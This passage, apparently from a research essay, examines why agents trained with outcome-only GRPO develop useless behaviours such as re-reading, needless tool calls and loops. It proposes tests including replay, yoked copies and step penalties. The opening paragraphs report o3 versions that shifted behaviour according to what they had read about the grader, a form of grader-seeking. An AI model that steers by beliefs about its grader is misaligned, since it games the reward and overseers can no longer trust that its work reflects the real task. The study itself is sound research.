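The documents described what the grader rewards, not how AI models behave, so the copies weren't simply imitating an example. A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the gap either, because both copies started with the same habits. Højmark and colleagues tested only two versions of o3 on this task, but the supposed grader's influence also tended to grow during training when they averaged over 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

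Psychologists use a similar test to tell habits from goals in rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, and see whether the rat still presses. In some experiments, rats with more training kept pressing while rats with less training stopped, as if a habit had replaced a goal. The o3 versions changed in the opposite direction, responding more to what they had read about the grader as training increased.

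Turner's account can accommodate this result if working out what the grader will reward is a habit that training strengthened because it led to reward. The practical difference remains, because such a model can change its behavior as soon as its beliefs about the grader change, without any new reward. But pursuit of its own score doesn't explain everything an agent does. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents.

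Habit and beliefs about the grader probably explain different behavior. Habit is the simpler explanation when an agent re-reads unchanged files or rewrites its to-do list and nothing in its reasoning concerns the grader. It is a poor explanation for behavior that reverses when only the agent's beliefs about the grader have changed.

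## Predictions for long-horizon agents and how to test them

Animal research and the mathematics of outcome-only training often make different predictions about which useless behaviors an agent will develop out of habit, rather than because of its beliefs about the grader. The table assumes plain GRPO, an accurate final grader and no penalty for extra steps. The last two columns refer to the mathematical prediction.

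| Behavior | Animal research predicts | The mathematics predicts | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless re-reading | Some growth as a by-product of useful reading, mostly late in the task | Growth as a by-product of useful reading, anywhere in the task | Moderate | Useful first reads increase in every copy but re-reading doesn't |
| Repeated checks near the end | Strong growth, because reward follows closely | No extra growth for coming late | High | The same useless check grows more when it comes late than when it comes early |
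| Fixed openings and closings | Closings become fixed before openings | Both can become fixed, usually on the most common harmless version | Moderate | Copies settle on rare versions as often as on common ones |
| Unneeded tool calls | Growth if they resemble useful calls or come just before reward | Growth alongside useful calls, and no decline afterward | Moderate | They decline during long training without any charge |
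| Reasoning that no longer helps | Decline once reward stops depending on it | Persistence | Moderate | It declines in most copies without any charge for length |
| Repeated retries | More persistence after irregular reward | More retries only if retrying sometimes worked in training | Low | Training with unreliable tools doesn't increase retries |
| Seeking displays of success | Growth, because the display becomes rewarding | No growth from the display itself | High | Agents come to prefer an empty passing message to a neutral one, but only if the updates include that choice |
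| Early steps unrelated to the result | Hardly any change | No average change, but as much drift as elsewhere | Moderate | Early steps vary much less between copies than equally common late ones |

Confidence is high for predictions that follow directly from how GRPO assigns credit. It is moderate for predictions that depend on how far learning spreads between contexts or how quickly habits drift, which nobody has measured well in long-horizon agents. It is low for predictions about retries because models also copy failed commands that are still in their context, which could hide any effect of training.

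More re-reading after training would fit both a delay gradient and uniform credit, so it would not distinguish between them. Position is a better test, because a delay gradient favors whatever the agent does just before the reward, while uniform credit favors no position. The two accounts also differ on fixed routines. Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons behaved most alike just before food. But all eight attempts at a coding task start from the same text, so GRPO compares their opening moves in an identical context, while by step 40 every attempt has a different history. Openings may therefore become fixed before closings.

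### Wasted steps in winning attempts

In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for bad actions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on simulated household tasks and a simulated online shop. They built a map of valid moves from successful attempts and called any action outside it unreasonable. About 42% of the actions in successful household attempts and 40% in successful shopping attempts were unreasonable by this definition. It leaves out valid but pointless loops and may count sensible moves that were missing from the map.

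The researchers then tested whether such actions affect what the agent does next. In one household task, the agent was standing at a desk with a keychain in its hand and 47 steps left. They let it continue 50 times with its true history and 50 times with four unreasonable actions added to that history. The added actions never took place in the simulated house, so the two conditions differed only in the text the agent saw. The agent succeeded in 82% of attempts with its true history and 58% with the added actions. With 50 attempts per condition, the true drop could plausibly be between 7 and 41 percentage points. The test also used only one starting point.

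Actions this harmful aren't incidental. By the formula for the average push, training should make them rarer, even though many winning attempts contain them. Their presence there therefore doesn't show that training strengthened them. To tell whether it did, we would need to know how common they were before training.

Withholding credit from unreasonable actions in winning attempts raised success on household tasks from 70.3% to 83.3%. This could have helped even if ordinary training had never strengthened those actions, because the method still penalized them in losing attempts and so acted as a penalty on whatever it labeled unreasonable. In the earlier example, where the agent re-reads a file 30% of the time and 40% of attempts pass either way, the credit from successes and the penalties from failures cancel. Removing the credit would change the total push toward re-reading from 0 to −5.04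 per 100 attempts. The labels did matter, since random labels in the full method cut success to about 48%.

Ding and colleagues also returned to four points in a failed 50-step attempt. At each point, they ruled out the agent's original action and let it continue 50 times. It succeeded 24% of the time when they changed step 3, 16% at step 28, 10% at step 40 and never at step 47. Earlier changes left more time to recover, so this doesn't show that early actions matter more in themselves. In a separate training experiment, penalizing earlier steps more heavily in failed attempts gave 81.5% success, compared with 83.3% when all steps shared the penalty equally, so position alone seems to be a poor guide to which steps to penalize.

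*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied wasted steps in mathematical reasoning. A language model marked the steps that later ones relied on. The training program then gave more credit to steps that supported the final answer, especially if they also made the correct answer more probable. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way used 8% to 31% fewer reasoning tokens than one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher. The savings seem to have come from fewer dead ends rather than terser writing. Much of the GRPO model's reasoning was evidently unnecessary, but the comparison doesn't show whether GRPO added it or just failed to remove it.

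### Tool calls that share the credit

Feng and colleagues measure the value of a tool call by making the agent answer just before the call and comparing that answer with the one it gives afterward. If both are right, the call was redundant and gets no credit for the final answer. If a right answer becomes wrong, the call was misleading. This test takes little compute, but it can't separate the effect of the call from the effect of the reasoning that follows. An agent may also do badly when forced to answer early, as Arditi's loan model did, which would make a useless call look useful.

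Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of outcome-only training increasing a mostly useless behavior, in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve math problems with Python, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO and rewarding only the final answer. Tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then continued training, subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each call when the answer was correct. Across three test sets, the resulting model made 1.7 calls per problem, compared with 5.1 for the model trained only on outcomes, and its average accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

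Since a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a call was worth its penalty if it raised the chance of success by at least 2.5 percentage points. Most calls evidently raised it by less. On grade-school problems, calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy. On one set of competition problems, they fell from 4.5 to 2.3 and accuracy fell from 40% to 36%, so some of the dropped calls had probably been helping.

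On average, training does not directly encourage calls that have no effect, so something else must explain why useless calls increased. Reinforcing useful calls on hard problems could have made the model call Python more often in general. Some calls may also have helped early in training and become unnecessary as the model improved. *What Broke & Why* describes a similar pattern in which agents trained without rewards for efficiency ran many nearly identical searches without becoming more accurate.

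In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a useful behavior can spread to situations where it doesn't help. They trained a model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which web search helps answer, and 500 math problems. In one run, every factual question carried a meaningless label that looked like a web-index entry. They then put the label on grade-school math problems.

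| Model | Searched with the label | Searched without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained without the label | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Trained with the label on factual questions | 40.1% | 0.9% |

No math problem in training had the label, so reward can't have directly strengthened searching on labeled math problems. The effect also depended on the model's existing associations. When the label on factual questions suggested Python instead of search, it raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. Labels that suggested Python had little effect when they appeared on the math problems in training, perhaps because the model made little progress on them.

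Unneeded calls are common in larger models too. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts at long research tasks by Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A judge model classified 68% of the tool calls as ones that could have been deleted or merged without losing evidence the answer needed. Calls that brought no new information were the most common kind and the least harmful. Repeated calls did more harm, partly because they sometimes turned into a loop that lasted until the agent reached its limit. Such loops always come at the end of an attempt, so a researcher who counted repetitions only by position could mistake them for the effect of a delay gradient.

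### Can a score find the decisive steps?

A score that reliably identified decisive steps would make all of these predictions easier to test. Haiyue Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared three common scores with the results of replaying household tasks from the same points. The first score was the agent's confidence in its action. The second, *implicit credit*, was derived from the probabilities the agent's model assigned to its actions, much as in the hindsight method of Tan and colleagues. The third was a judge model's rating.

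Implicit credit mostly followed the action's original probability, with a median rank correlation of 0.75. After controlling for that probability, implicit credit had almost no correlation with the effect measured by replay. In one attempt, the agent tried to pick up the same cloth four times in a row, and the scorer's confidence in the repeats was above 99.99%. Training on such a score could reward repetition for being predictable. Low confidence was no better than chance at finding decisive steps, since the 13.1% of steps with the lowest confidence included 11.9% of the decisive ones.

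The October 2026 revision makes only cautious claims about how useful these scores are. The judge's ratings agreed modestly with replay. In 30 failed attempts, taking a promising alternative action at steps chosen by confidence or implicit credit raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. But that was only 3.3 points more than taking an alternative at randomly chosen steps, a difference that could be due to chance.

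Replay is also noisy. Zhang ran two independent sets of replays on the same 172 steps, with 16 continuations per condition in each set. The estimated effects had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 between the sets, but a rank correlation of only 0.33. Replay probably identified a few steps with large effects but could not reliably order the rest. Even a perfect score would have had a rank correlation of only about 0.6 with one set of replays, so noise in the replays may explain part of the scores' poor results.

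Jung and colleagues had more success using a judge only to choose a promising stretch of steps. They gave that stretch extra credit only if replay showed that it helped. The relative improvement over GRPO was 9.9% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

### Remove a step and replay

To test whether the bug-fixing agent's second reading of the settings file matters, researchers could save the agent's state just after that reading and let the agent finish from there, both with the reading in its text and with it deleted. The files are the same in both cases. The number of remaining steps must also be the same, or the agent might do better after the deletion only because it has more steps left.

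If about half of attempts succeed, the estimated difference has a standard error of 18 percentage points with 16 continuations per condition and 10 points with 50. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 800 per condition, which is impractical for every step. But researchers usually want to know about a habit, such as re-reading, rather than a single step. They could take 800 separate occasions of re-reading and, for each, run one continuation with the re-reading and one without it. This estimates the habit's average effect, which also determines the average push that training gives it.

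If success stays the same, re-reading doesn't contribute to it, at least within the precision of the experiment. If success falls, re-reading was helping the agent, perhaps by reminding it of a setting it needed later. If success rises, re-reading is harmful, and the training updates that result from its effect on success should be making it rarer. If it still became more frequent, that would suggest that reinforcement of other behavior was spreading to it or that the grader had a mistake.

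### Train several copies

The earlier test with ten copies of the agent would show whether habits differ between copies. Ding and colleagues trained three copies for each method, which is enough for a rough estimate of success rates but too few for this test, because all three would drift upward by chance one time in eight.

Researchers should also measure the probability each copy assigns to re-reading in the same few hundred saved situations, because copies that get into different situations may re-read at different rates for that reason alone. In Haiyue Zhang's experiments, models trained with different kinds of credit mostly chose the same actions but assigned them clearly different probabilities, a difference that counting actions alone would have missed.

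Changing the number of attempts per update is another way to test for drift. If drift caused the spread between copies, using four times as many attempts with the same learning rate and number of updates should roughly halve it. In the earlier example, the typical movement in log-odds over 100 updates would fall from 1.8 to 0.9. A shift that all the copies share should stay about the same size.

### Give one agent another's rewards

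Psychologists often pair an animal that earns its food with a *yoked* animal that gets food at the same moments, whatever it does. Similarly, one copy of a language model could train normally while a yoked copy attempts the same tasks. Each of the yoked copy's attempts would get the reward that the first copy earned on its same-numbered attempt at that task.

Skinner's account predicts that a yoked animal, which is rewarded whenever another animal earns a reward, will develop superstitions. A yoked copy trained with GRPO should on average acquire none, because its rewards don't depend on what it does. Yoking is also a better control than assigning rewards by coin flip, because a yoked copy gets the same pattern of rewards as the normally trained agent at every stage. That agent gets fewer groups with mixed rewards as it approaches perfect success, while coin flips keep producing them.

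Suppose researchers train ten normal copies and ten yoked ones:

| Re-reading in normal copies | Re-reading in yoked copies | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in nearly all | No consistent change | It helps, or spreads from something that helps |
| Rises in nearly all | Rises about as much | A bias in the training method acts on an existing habit |
| Rises in some, falls in others | Rises in some, falls in others | Drift |
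| No consistent change | Rises in nearly all | Real rewards hold back a habit that the method's bias favors, or the yoked copies have lost skill |

Loss of skill is a serious problem because random rewards can damage a model's abilities, and a confused agent may re-read files because it is stuck. Researchers could compare the copies early in training, while their success rates are still similar, or test them all from the same saved situations.

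Comparisons also need the same number of updates in each condition. In Haiyue Zhang's training experiments, some ways of assigning credit gave many steps a weight of zero, and the program dropped those steps. As a result, the number of updates per round ranged from 8 to 112, even with identical budgets. Differences in how far the models moved from their starting weights mostly tracked the number of updates. An experiment that leaves a habit out of the updates could have the same problem.

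### Make the same task longer

To test the effect of task length, researchers could give the agent the same bug in every run and make the agent open a log one page at a time, so that the task takes 20, 60 or 180 steps. Comparing easy short tasks with hard long ones would mix the effects of length and difficulty. At one randomly chosen point, early or late, the harness would also offer to show a status page that never changes and is unrelated to the bug.

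If credit faded with distance from the reward, as in rats, the agent should learn to open the status page more often when the page appears late in the task than when it appears early, and reward should affect early openings even less in longer tasks. With uniform credit, neither position nor task length should make a consistent difference. To check that the experiment can detect fading credit, researchers could repeat it with credit set to halve every few steps back from the reward. If early and late choices still changed by the same amount, the experiment would be too insensitive to count against either account.

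The comparison needs the same number of attempts at each length, because the number required to detect an effect of size δ grows as 1/δ². It also needs similar success rates and a training method that doesn't divide credit by the length of the attempt. The agent's full history has to fit in its context, because otherwise reopening a page may become useful.

Longer attempts will probably contain more useless steps because they give the agent more opportunities to take them. If longer tasks also strengthen incidental behavior, the agent should take useless steps at a larger share of those opportunities.

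### Charge a little for each step

Adding a small penalty for each step tests whether useless behavior, such as re-reading, persists because nothing penalizes it. If re-reading falls and the success rate stays the same, the lack of a penalty was enough to sustain it. If the success rate falls too, some of the re-reading was useful. If re-reading doesn't change, the penalty may be too small to detect, or re-reading may have become so common that training rarely includes an attempt without it.

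Testing several penalties for a step would be more informative than testing one. By the earlier formula, the push toward a step is proportional to δ − c, its benefit minus its penalty, so a habit should start to decline once the penalty exceeds the benefit. Researchers could compare the penalty at which the decline starts with the benefit measured by replay. Suppose a second test run raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, a benefit of 0.002, but the agent keeps making it until the penalty reaches 0.01. Something other than the second run's own usefulness must then be supporting the habit, most likely generalization from test runs that help more.

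Penalties on an agent's steps have to start small and preferably late. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. Ye and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward collapsed toward making no tool calls. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their penalty only after the model had learned to use its tool. The same order would suit the bug-fixing agent. The first phase would show which habits outcome-only training produces, and the second would show which of them persist when each step is penalized.
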